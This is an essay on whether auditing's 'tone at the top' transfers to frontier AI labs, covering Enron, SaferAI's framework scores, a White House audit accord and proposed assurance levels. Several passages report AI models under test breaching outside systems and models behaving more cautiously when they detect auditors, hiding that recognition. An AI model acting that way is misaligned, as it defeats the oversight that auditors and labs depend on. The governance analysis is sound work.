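# Does "tone at the top" carry over from financial auditing to frontier AI labs?

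## What tone at the top means in auditing, and what Enron showed

Tone at the top is the attitude to integrity and control that a company's directors and senior executives show by what they say, reward and tolerate. Auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's financial statements, have treated it since the late 1980s as a condition for reliable accounts. Risk specialists and regulators now also apply the idea to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its role in an audit is fairly narrow, because auditors check the accounts whatever they think of the leaders, though their view affects how much checking they do. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, is the usual example of a company whose leaders did not practise the tone they professed, but the outside checks on it failed as well.

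### From the Treadway report to COSO

The phrase got its standing from the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), a private body funded by five American accounting and finance associations. It is usually called the Treadway Commission after its chairman, James Treadway, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its members spent two years studying why companies publish false accounts. They concluded that the tone set by top management is "the most important factor contributing to the integrity of the financial reporting process". By tone they meant the corporate culture in which a company prepares its financial reports. They warned that fraud becomes more likely when managers are lax, even if the company's written rules are impressive.

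The Treadway Commission's evidence included a study of 119 fraud actions that the SEC brought between 1981 and 1986. In those companies, managers had repeatedly overridden the internal controls, the procedures that prevent or detect errors and misconduct. A rule that two people must approve a payment will stop a dishonest clerk, but it does much less against a chief executive who can order both to sign. Auditors call this management override, and it explains why the commission looked beyond the procedures to the people in charge of them.

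The ranking of tone above everything else was a judgement, though, and was not based on measurement. The Commission tried and failed to estimate how much fraudulent reporting took place, so it could not work out what share a lax tone had caused.

It also recommended that every listed company adopt a written code of conduct, and said that whether a code works depends above all on the attitude and behaviour of the top officers and directors. Employees should understand that they can be fired for breaking the code and that nobody is exempt.

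The same five associations, as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), then turned these ideas into something a company could assess. Their 1992 framework, *Internal Control*, has five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Tone belongs to the control environment, the organisation-wide conditions under which all the other controls operate. COSO wrote that the chief executive influences it more than any other individual, but acknowledged that management can override the whole system. It relied on a strong and active board to catch managers who do.

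COSO's updated *Internal Control* (2013) sets out five principles for the control environment. An organisation should show commitment to integrity, have a board independent of management, set clear lines of authority, attract and keep competent people, and hold individuals accountable for their part in control. The control environment also includes performance measures, incentives and rewards. An assessor should therefore look at more than speeches about honesty, and may learn more from a bonus plan.

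### What an auditor does with it

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, sets standards for auditors of US listed companies and inspects their work.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, the standard on assessing risk, the auditor gathers evidence about a company's leaders, starting with executive officers' employment and pay contracts. The auditor should also consider following earnings calls, finding out about special bonuses and asking how the company approves executives' expenses. The auditor has to ask managers whether they know of any fraud and how they communicate their views on ethical behaviour to employees, and ask internal auditors whether they know of managers overriding controls. The auditor also questions more junior employees, such as those who process unusual transactions. Managers' answers need corroboration more than most, because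 managers are often in the best position to commit fraud. Under SEC guidance (2023), auditors should also consider whether a company's public statements contradict management's own assessment of its control environment.

Next the auditor judges the control environment. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which applies when the audit also covers internal control, makes this step compulsory and sets three points to assess:

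- whether management's philosophy and operating style promote effective control;
- whether people in the company develop and understand sound ethical values, "particularly of top management";
- whether the board or its audit committee understands and exercises its oversight.

Good evidence on these points is hard to get. The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, on how auditors respond to risk, warns that management's operating style may leave no documents behind. *AS 2401*, on fraud, warns that the auditor may be unable to observe the attitudes that let people justify fraud to themselves. The PCAOB therefore says that audit team members must set aside any belief that management is honest when they discuss how fraud might happen, and should assume neither honesty nor dishonesty throughout the audit. Character is an unreliable guide anyway, because under enough pressure, as the PCAOB puts it, "even otherwise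 honest individuals can commit fraud."

The auditor may then test other controls less if this judgement is favourable and more if it is unfavourable. The PCAOB describes some parts of the control environment as having an "important, but indirect" effect on misstatements. If weaknesses run through the whole control environment, the auditor may need more persuasive evidence from the accounts themselves. The auditor must treat any fraud by a senior manager, even one too small to matter to investors, as a sign of a material weakness, meaning a flaw that could let a serious misstatement through.

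However auditors assess the controls, they must still do some direct testing of every significant account and disclosure, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence. Direct testing means counting stock, confirming contract terms with customers and tracing figures to documents from independent sources.

The auditor must include the risk of override among the fraud risks at every company, even those whose leaders make an excellent impression, and AS 2401 prescribes three procedures to address it. The auditor examines journal entries for signs such as round numbers, unexplained entries at the end of the period, and entries by people who do not normally make them. The auditor also compares last year's estimates with what happened, to see whether management's errors lean in one direction. Finally, the auditor asks what business purpose each significant unusual transaction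 had.

### Enron: a code, a waiver and a well-paid auditor

Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. In July 2000 its chairman and chief executive, Kenneth Lay, had sent employees a 64-page code of ethics with a foreword asking them to conduct the company's business honestly. An outsider judging Enron's tone from its documents would have found little to object to.

By then Enron's board had waived the code's central rule for the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. The rule barred employees from holding a financial interest in a business that dealt with Enron unless the chief executive found that the interest did the company no harm. In June and October 1999 the directors approved arrangements for Fastow to run private partnerships that traded with Enron, which put him on both sides of the deals. A committee of the board, led by the law professor William Powers, reported in February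 2002 that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the deals.

The partnerships helped Enron report higher earnings. Enron used related entities to "hedge" its investments, which should mean that somebody else bears the loss if an investment falls. But these entities relied largely on Enron's own shares to pay. When the investments and the shares fell together, the hedges were worthless and Enron still bore the loss. The Powers committee found that the hedges had raised reported earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001.

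Pay had a similar influence. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the board found that Enron had paid about $750 million in cash bonuses for 2000, a year in which it reported net income of $975 million. Lay received more than $140 million that year, most of it from share options, whose value rose with the share price and therefore with the earnings investors believed Enron had made. Under COSO's definition, these payments are part of the control environment, just as the code is.

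Three outside checks should have caught the discrepancy. One was the accounting rules, which let a company keep a special-purpose entity (a legal shell with a narrow task) off its books if an outside investor controlled the entity and put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Enron's executives designed transactions to meet that minimum, but a partnership named Chewco fell short of it.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron paid it $52 million for 2000, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. According to the Powers committee, Andersen had also billed $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and Fastow transactions, so it was auditing deals it had helped to shape. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about Fastow's conflict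 of interest and the prospect of fees reaching $100 million a year, and they kept Enron. Carl Bass, an in-house specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Soon after the meeting, Andersen removed him from Enron matters after the company complained.

The SEC was the remaining support, and its staff reviewed none of the annual reports that Enron filed after 1997.

Tone still mattered at Enron. The directors exempted a senior officer from the code, which is exactly what the Treadway Commission had warned against, and the fraud fits the Commission's account fairly well. But the tone that mattered was hard to observe independently. It was visible in board minutes, pay records and partnership agreements, and the people who had access to them were either Enron's directors or advisers Enron paid. Several of the warning signs now in AS 2401 closely match the Fastow deals: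 related parties outside the consolidated accounts, a counterparty that cannot pay without the company's support, and a transaction that helps the company reach a financial target. An auditor who checked for these signs would have had reason to object without judging Lay's character.

### What has stood behind tone since 2002

According to the PCAOB, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 in response to a series of fraudulent reporting scandals. Fifteen years earlier, the Treadway Commission had considered a statutory body to regulate auditors and judged it unnecessary, provided that every firm auditing listed companies had to join a professional organisation with peer review and independent oversight, and that the SEC punished firms that failed to correct their faults. Peer review did not protect Enron's investors, and weeks after the bankruptcy Andersen announced that a rival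 firm, Deloitte & Touche, had given it a clean peer review report.

An auditor who assesses tone today can therefore rely on a good deal of machinery:

- Accounting standards, which a separate board writes, tell the auditor what a correct entry looks like. The auditor can call an entry wrong without calling anyone dishonest.
- External auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and a committee of independent directors hires them and sets their fees.
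- The PCAOB inspects the audit firms and can discipline them.
- The SEC must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and it can take companies and executives to court.
- The chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify each annual and quarterly report, including that they have told the auditors of any fraud involving managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison.

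Certification is the item closest to tone itself, because leaders who could once merely profess an attitude must now sign for it under threat of criminal penalty. The Act also requires companies to disclose when they waive their code of ethics for a senior financial officer, so a waiver like Fastow's would now have to be public.

The company under audit still pays the auditor, which was also a weakness in Andersen's day. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* lists tight deadlines and pressure on fees among the ways a client can distract auditors from the risk of fraud.

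### Misreporting under a kind finance chief

All of this assumes that a good tone makes misreporting less likely. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in two studies in *Why financial executives do bad things* and got a result that fits it poorly. The first study examined how finance executives deciding whether to misreport earnings were influenced by the tone of the chief financial officer (CFO) together with a "slippery slope", in which small indiscretions come before the serious one. The executives were willing to misreport when the CFO set a positive tone, with or without the slippery slope. A negative tone did not help move them from small indiscretions to misreporting.

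In the study, "positive" meant being kind to employees and not aggressive about earnings. A finance chief could meet that description without ever rejecting a false entry or disciplining anyone for making one. The result therefore does not refute the Treadway Commission, whose idea of tone included enforcement. A choice in an experiment is also weaker evidence than conduct in a real company. Still, the result counts against the common habit of taking a decent, relaxed manager as a sign of honest books.

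Rose and colleagues connect their findings with pro-organisational behaviour, which is wrongdoing that people commit for the good of the company. A speech at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which CCB Journal's *Tone At The Top* reproduces from a regulator's 2006 report, illustrates an appeal to such loyalty. The executive in charge of internal audit told the internal auditors, whose job was to check the figures, that they must be "obsessed" with an earnings target of $6.46 a share. The executive said that their chief executive had given them the chance to earn well beyond their salaries, so they had a "moral obligation" to help reach the target. The pressure for earnings was strong, so the case does not match the positive tone of the experiment, but a well-liked leader can appeal to gratitude more easily than a feared one.

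In the second study, auditors assessed executives' decisions under the same conditions. They saw a higher risk of fraud when the finance chief set a negative tone, although the executives in the first study had been ready to misreport under a pleasant finance chief. The slippery slope did not affect the auditors' assessments.

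## Scoring the tone of AI lab leaders from documents

Auditors who judge a company's tone can read its executives' contracts, question junior staff and ask for records. People who rate frontier AI labs from outside have little of that access and work mainly from what the labs publish. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has scored the tone of twelve AI companies this way and gave xAI the same mark as Anthropic. An independent panel later gave xAI a failing grade for safety overall. The tone score is weak evidence of what a lab's leaders reward and tolerate, though in fairness SaferAI claims only to rate documents, and tone makes up less than 1% of its total score. Research on ordinary companies suggests that outsiders would learn more from employees' views of their managers.

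### How the idea reached AI governance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI. It criticizes the labs' safety frameworks, the published policies on identifying and limiting severe risks, for making little use of what other industries know about managing risk. Drawing on aviation and nuclear power, it proposes a four-part system: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risk to that level, and governing the whole process. Governance includes naming a person responsible for each risk, having the board oversee managers, and setting up an audit function that can challenge managers' decisions. It also includes risk culture, meaning staff attitudes and habits around risk. Campos and colleagues hold that tone at the top ultimately drives every aspect of that culture. The Treadway Commission held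 a similar view about financial reporting.

European regulators have taken up the idea too. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers them. Under its Measure 8.3, companies promise to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by having leaders set the tone by clearly communicating the company's safety framework to staff.

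Kenneth Lay would have passed that test when he sent Enron's employees a code of ethics with his own foreword. But the measure also includes signs that are harder to produce, such as incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns.

### What earns a score for tone

SaferAI turned the proposal into a scoring system. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from Campos and colleagues. The system's four parts count equally towards the total.

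For each criterion, the scorer chooses one of seven values. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the criterion, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment with few details, and 50% for decent information with important gaps. Increasingly thorough treatment gets 75%, 90% or 100%. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may". One researcher scored all the governance criteria, including tone, and two others then checked the scores for consistency between companies.

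To do well on what Stelling and colleagues call "tone from the top", a safety framework must contain "language that makes clear the company has a strong commitment" to managing the risks of its models. This criterion is about wording, whereas tone in auditing covers what leaders say, reward and tolerate. A framework is evidence only of what leaders say, and weak evidence even of that, because it is a company document and readers cannot tell which executives share the attitude it expresses.

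The highest score was 50%, shared by Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. OpenAI, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver got 25%, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere got 10%.

According to the scorers' published reasons, Anthropic earned its mark with statements such as its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. xAI earned the same mark for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", warning that advanced models could help people build weapons, and noting that the public worries about losing control of AI. OpenAI had also committed itself to safety, but it lost marks because it did not discuss the risks or how to balance them against the benefits. By that reasoning, OpenAI could probably double its score by adding a few paragraphs about the dangers of its models, without changing its practices.

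The scores for OpenAI's and xAI's organisation suggest the opposite. OpenAI received 90% each for the internal group that advises its managers on risk and for its board's safety committee. xAI received 0% on both criteria because its framework mentions neither kind of body.

### xAI's tone score and its promise of outside testing

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. Between the two, in July, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a score sheet with the same governance criteria and weights as SaferAI's. On that sheet xAI had 25% for tone and 50% for involving external auditors. In SaferAI's revised study it has 50% for tone and 10% for external auditors. The July scores belong to the draft, because the recommendations to xAI in the summer edition of the Future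 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still refer to a "current draft safety framework".

Stelling and colleagues attribute the lower audit score to the August rewrite. In February xAI had committed to letting outside testers attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. In August it wrote only that it "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat with a statement that it may do so.

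xAI's tone score therefore doubled between two versions of its framework, even though xAI had weakened its promise of outside testing. The rewrite may not have caused the rise, which Stelling and colleagues do not explain. Scores can change even when the text does not. OpenAI's score for having people who can challenge management fell from 75% to 50%, although OpenAI had not updated its framework since April 2025. The scorers may have judged wording that was already in xAI's draft more generously the second time.

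xAI's conduct in those months gives little support to the higher mark. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, despite having committed itself to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the limits on cyber capabilities that xAI had set in its draft. The final version, a month later, no longer contained those limits.

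### SaferAI's defence

Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a process, and acknowledge that they cannot check whether the process is any good. They also do not claim to measure conduct. They say a company may manage risk better in private than its documents suggest, or may make detailed commitments and then fail to keep them, and that outsiders cannot tell which without independent auditing.

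They looked only at frameworks partly because SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, which risked favouring large companies that publish a lot. A research paper may also describe something a lab tried once, whereas a framework is a formal commitment. In California a framework also has legal force, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own.

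The legal argument is weaker for tone than for other criteria. A regulator can check whether a company ran a test it had promised, but would find it very hard to prove that xAI had failed to consider safety "seriously".

SaferAI's best defence is the small weight it gives to tone. Tone is a third of the score for culture, culture is 10% of the score for governance, and governance is 25% of the total. Tone therefore counts for about 0.8% of the total (0.33 × 0.10 × 0.25), both on the July 2025 score sheet and in the revised study. The rise in xAI's tone score added about 0.2 percentage points to its total. The criterion on external auditors counts for 2.5%, so the fall in xAI's score on it from 50% to 10% lowered the total by one percentage point. Together, the two changes rightly lowered xAI's total.

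The low weight is hard to reconcile with the view that tone drives all of risk culture, unless SaferAI thinks tone is important but doubts that anyone can judge it from a document.

SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest in one of the twelve ratings. It helped write the framework of G42, which has one of the four highest scores for tone and the third-highest total score.

### A panel with more evidence

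The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using material collected up to 3 June 2026. They considered the safety frameworks along with test results, safety incidents, the companies' positions on regulation and their treatment of whistleblowers. The panel gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

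| Company | Tone, Stelling and colleagues | Whole framework, Stelling and colleagues | Panel grade, winter 2025 | Panel grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 25% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 10% | 21% | D | D+ |
| xAI | 50% | 16% | D | F |

The grades do not refute the tone scores, because the two measure different things at different dates. SaferAI scored one aspect of each framework, and for Anthropic it used the May 2025 version, written before the company withdrew its promise to pause. The panel graded safety practice in general and had evidence from the first half of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's winter *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, is closer in time to the frameworks SaferAI scored, and it gave xAI a D.

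In SaferAI's study, xAI has the lowest total of the five labs in the table, less than half of Anthropic's, yet the two have the same score for tone. Across all twelve companies, the four that scored 50% for tone average 23% for the whole framework, compared with 17% for the other eight. Without Anthropic, their average drops to about 19%. Twelve companies are too few to be conclusive, but a high score for tone has so far been a poor guide even to the rest of the same document.

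The panel similarly found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public statements did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their stance on legislation, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". xAI had written that it took safety seriously, but the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. It considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company.

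These are expert judgements. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check how much a lab's reputation influenced its grades.

### Professed values in ordinary companies

Researchers compared companies' words with other evidence well before anyone scored AI labs. Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, searched the annual reports that US listed companies filed between 1994 and 2006 for terms related to ethics. Companies that used such terms were more likely to be "sin stocks" (in industries such as tobacco and gambling), to face class-action lawsuits and to score poorly on measures of corporate governance. The researchers concluded that managers who portray their company as ethical are more likely to be misleading the public.

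Part of this may have a more innocent explanation. A tobacco company, or one that expects to be sued, has more reason than most to discuss ethics in its annual report. AI labs could be similar, since a lab with more dangerous models has more risks to write about. Under either explanation, the amount of ethical language is weak evidence in a company's favour.

In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales found no link between the values that S&P 500 companies advertised on their websites and how well the companies performed. However, US companies did perform better when their employees said in surveys that managers were honest and that managers' actions matched their words.

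The study measured performance as financial success, so it does not show that employees' views predict safe conduct. The finding is also a correlation, and people may think better of their managers when the company is doing well. It does suggest that employees know something about their leaders that outsiders cannot learn from a company's website, and a safety framework is closer to the website as a source of evidence.

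### Evidence that would be harder to fake

An anonymous staff survey is the obvious place to start, and the EU's code already mentions one. xAI's framework also includes a staff survey, which helped it score 50% for risk culture, but the questions are about future developments in AI, such as gains in capability. A useful survey would cover whether managers listen to safety concerns and whether employees have seen colleagues suffer for raising them, and an outside organisation would need to run it. The Future of Life Institute sends the labs a questionnaire, but the companies fill it in themselves, and xAI did not return one for the summer 2026 edition.

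Surveys have weaknesses too. Employees who hold shares in a lab may hesitate to say anything that could lower its value, and members of a small safety team may doubt that their answers are anonymous.

Budgets are harder to fake than statements about safety, because staff and computing power assigned to safety research can't be used for other work, and an auditor could check the figures against payroll and computing records. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a lab that wanted to look generous could relabel a good deal of ordinary development as safety research.

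Records of overruled objections would come closest to what auditors mean by management override. OpenAI already has the material for such a record. Under its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leaders on whether safeguards are sufficient, the leaders can approve or reject its recommendation, and the company documents the group's reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's panel wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group. Even if the leaders keep that power, OpenAI could publish how often they have used it and why. Anthropic went some way toward this by promising, in the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, to periodically release information about internal reports of possible non-compliance.

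A count of zero overrides could mean that leaders always follow the advice, or that advisers have learned not to object. Readers would also need to know how many objections there were and what happened to the people who made them. If the company compiled the count itself, readers would again be relying on its word, unless someone independent could check the count against the minutes.

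## The White House accord: outside auditors without settled standards

An outside auditor could examine more than the documents that SaferAI had to rely on, and six AI companies have promised the White House to each hire one by the end of 2026. The promised audits follow the structure of a financial audit fairly closely, but they lack most of what makes a financial auditor's opinion reliable: a standard that somebody else wrote, rules on independence, inspection of the auditors and a penalty for misleading them. State and European law fill some of these gaps, but no American law requires an audit of a frontier lab before 2028. Until then, what auditors find will depend a good deal on the honesty of the leaders who hire them.

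### Four layers and five deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it, each company should have four layers of control:

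- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

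The clause on hacking follows a run of accidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems.

A listed company has the same four layers as the accord: internal controls, internal audit, the external auditor and the audit committee. But a financial auditor must also judge the control environment, and the accord has no equivalent duty. None of the accord's layers covers how a lab pays its executives or how often they override their safety staff.

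The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI (Elon Musk runs both). According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

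This sequence is odd because the auditor arrives up to a month before the minimum standards, and managers may choose the auditor before the board committee has met. At a listed company, the committee hires the auditor. Stan also points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law may later make sense, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

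| Part of an audit | Listed company | Frontier AI lab, December 2026 | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim examined | Annual accounts in a set format | Reports on models and safety frameworks, each in the lab's own format | Exists in part |
| Standard | Accounting rules from a separate board | The lab's own framework, or the EU's voluntary code | Mostly missing, some planned |
| Independence | Ban on most consulting; board committee hires the auditor | The accord's word "independent", without a definition | Missing from the accord |
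| Access | Records, staff, and confirmation from banks and customers | Whatever the lab agrees to | Planned in Illinois |
| Inspector of the auditors | PCAOB | None | Planned in California |
| Penalty for a false statement | Fines, prison, investors' lawsuits | None in the accord; fines under state and EU law | Exists in part |

### What the auditor would check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for AI audits. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the field growing. The paper calls financial auditing perhaps the richest source of analogies, "both positive and cautionary". It recommends that AI auditors, like financial auditors, both verify specific claims and assess the internal controls behind them.

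Both jobs have a fairly natural counterpart at an AI lab. The nearest thing to a financial statement is the system card, in which a lab reports a model's test results and known risks. An auditor can repeat some of the tests and compare the results. Safety measures, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, resemble internal controls, and an auditor can try to get past them.

The analogy weakens because a year's accounts describe a period that has closed, while a company can change an AI system at any time, for example by giving a model a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

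A system card also covers one model or system, while consolidated accounts are supposed to cover the whole company. An auditor might correctly find a lab's best-known product safe and miss a riskier version that staff use internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Enron's investors had a similar problem with entities that the company kept off its books.

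Unlike a ledger, an AI model may respond differently depending on who is auditing it. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models change their behaviour according to whom they take the user to be. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes the experiment, in which researchers changed the identity presented to the model but kept the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI labs more cautiously. Newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, so an auditor may not notice.

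An auditor needs a standard to compare test results with, even when the results are honest. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so an auditor could check whether a lab had followed its own standard but would have no agreed basis for calling that standard too weak. Krywko found in September that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, which is a start, but the companies under audit would then be writing the rules together.

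### Independence and access

The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) makes this criticism in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the criticism is correct. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a lab's controls and then reviews them, much as Andersen did with Enron's partnerships.

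Another danger is that auditors will compete by offering cheaper, less thorough audits. An auditor of technology companies argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The writer has a commercial interest in that protection, but a lab that only has to "hire an external auditor" has little reason to choose the most demanding one.

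Brundage and colleagues use Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The accord has six signatories, so a specialist AI auditor would probably start out in that position. Brundage and colleagues suggest remedies that include disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms. They also want someone other than the lab to pay for the more demanding audits.

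The accord also does not settle how much access outside auditors should get. Shortly before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier labs. At Anthropic, they would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

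Krywko put this proposal to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he worries that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. He also thinks a right to redact defeats the purpose.

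Access to people matters especially for judging tone. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A system card would probably not mention such a dispute. An auditor who could interview the staff and read the emails might have learned of it before the hack.

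### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The cost figures in their paper are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through a software interface; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
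| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

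The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Labs have already tried AAL-1. An early example is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 if labs and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. The accord specifies no level, so a company could probably satisfy it with a three-week test of one model.

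The top two levels are out of reach for technical reasons. At AAL-3, the auditor must be able to rule out large undisclosed training runs. That requires accounting for how the lab uses its computing power, backed by logs that nobody can secretly alter. Brundage and colleagues say this is hard to do well. AAL-4 would also require proof from the hardware, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering.

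Labs also need a way to let outsiders inspect a model without risking its theft. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that keeps both the model and the auditor's tests private, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The paper puts AAL-3 at early 2027 and AAL-4 at late 2027 at the earliest, if large investments begin soon.

Money usually leaves a trace outside the company, so financial auditors can ask a bank or a customer to confirm a figure. But a training run in a lab's own data centre may leave little for an outsider to confirm beyond chip purchases and electricity bills.

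At AAL-1, the level now in use, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, which the PCAOB does not let financial auditors do. An AI audit at this level therefore depends more on tone at the top than a financial audit does, but the auditor sees too little to judge that tone.

### Who would inspect the auditors

Nobody yet inspects AI auditors as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, which would make them more legitimate, and the body could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because most governments struggle to recruit enough experts and keep up with the technology. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the full audit reports and could inspect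 the audit itself.

California has gone furthest towards building something similar. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two measures that California legislators passed in 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency would convene working groups to write standards for AI auditors. AB 1405 would create a state register and bar anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and supported the California measures at hearings.

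A register of audit firms is much weaker than the PCAOB unless someone also inspects the firms' work. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes a stronger link between audits and consequences by requiring a government licence for frontier models. The licence would depend on an audit by an approved firm against standards from a neutral technical agency.

### What the law requires in December 2026

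Frontier AI now has regulators. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for violating this ban or for breaking their own framework. The fine is the closest American counterpart to the penalties for false financial accounts, but the maximum is about what a lab would pay for a single AAL-2 audit.

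New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers can already register. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither the RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires an independent audit.

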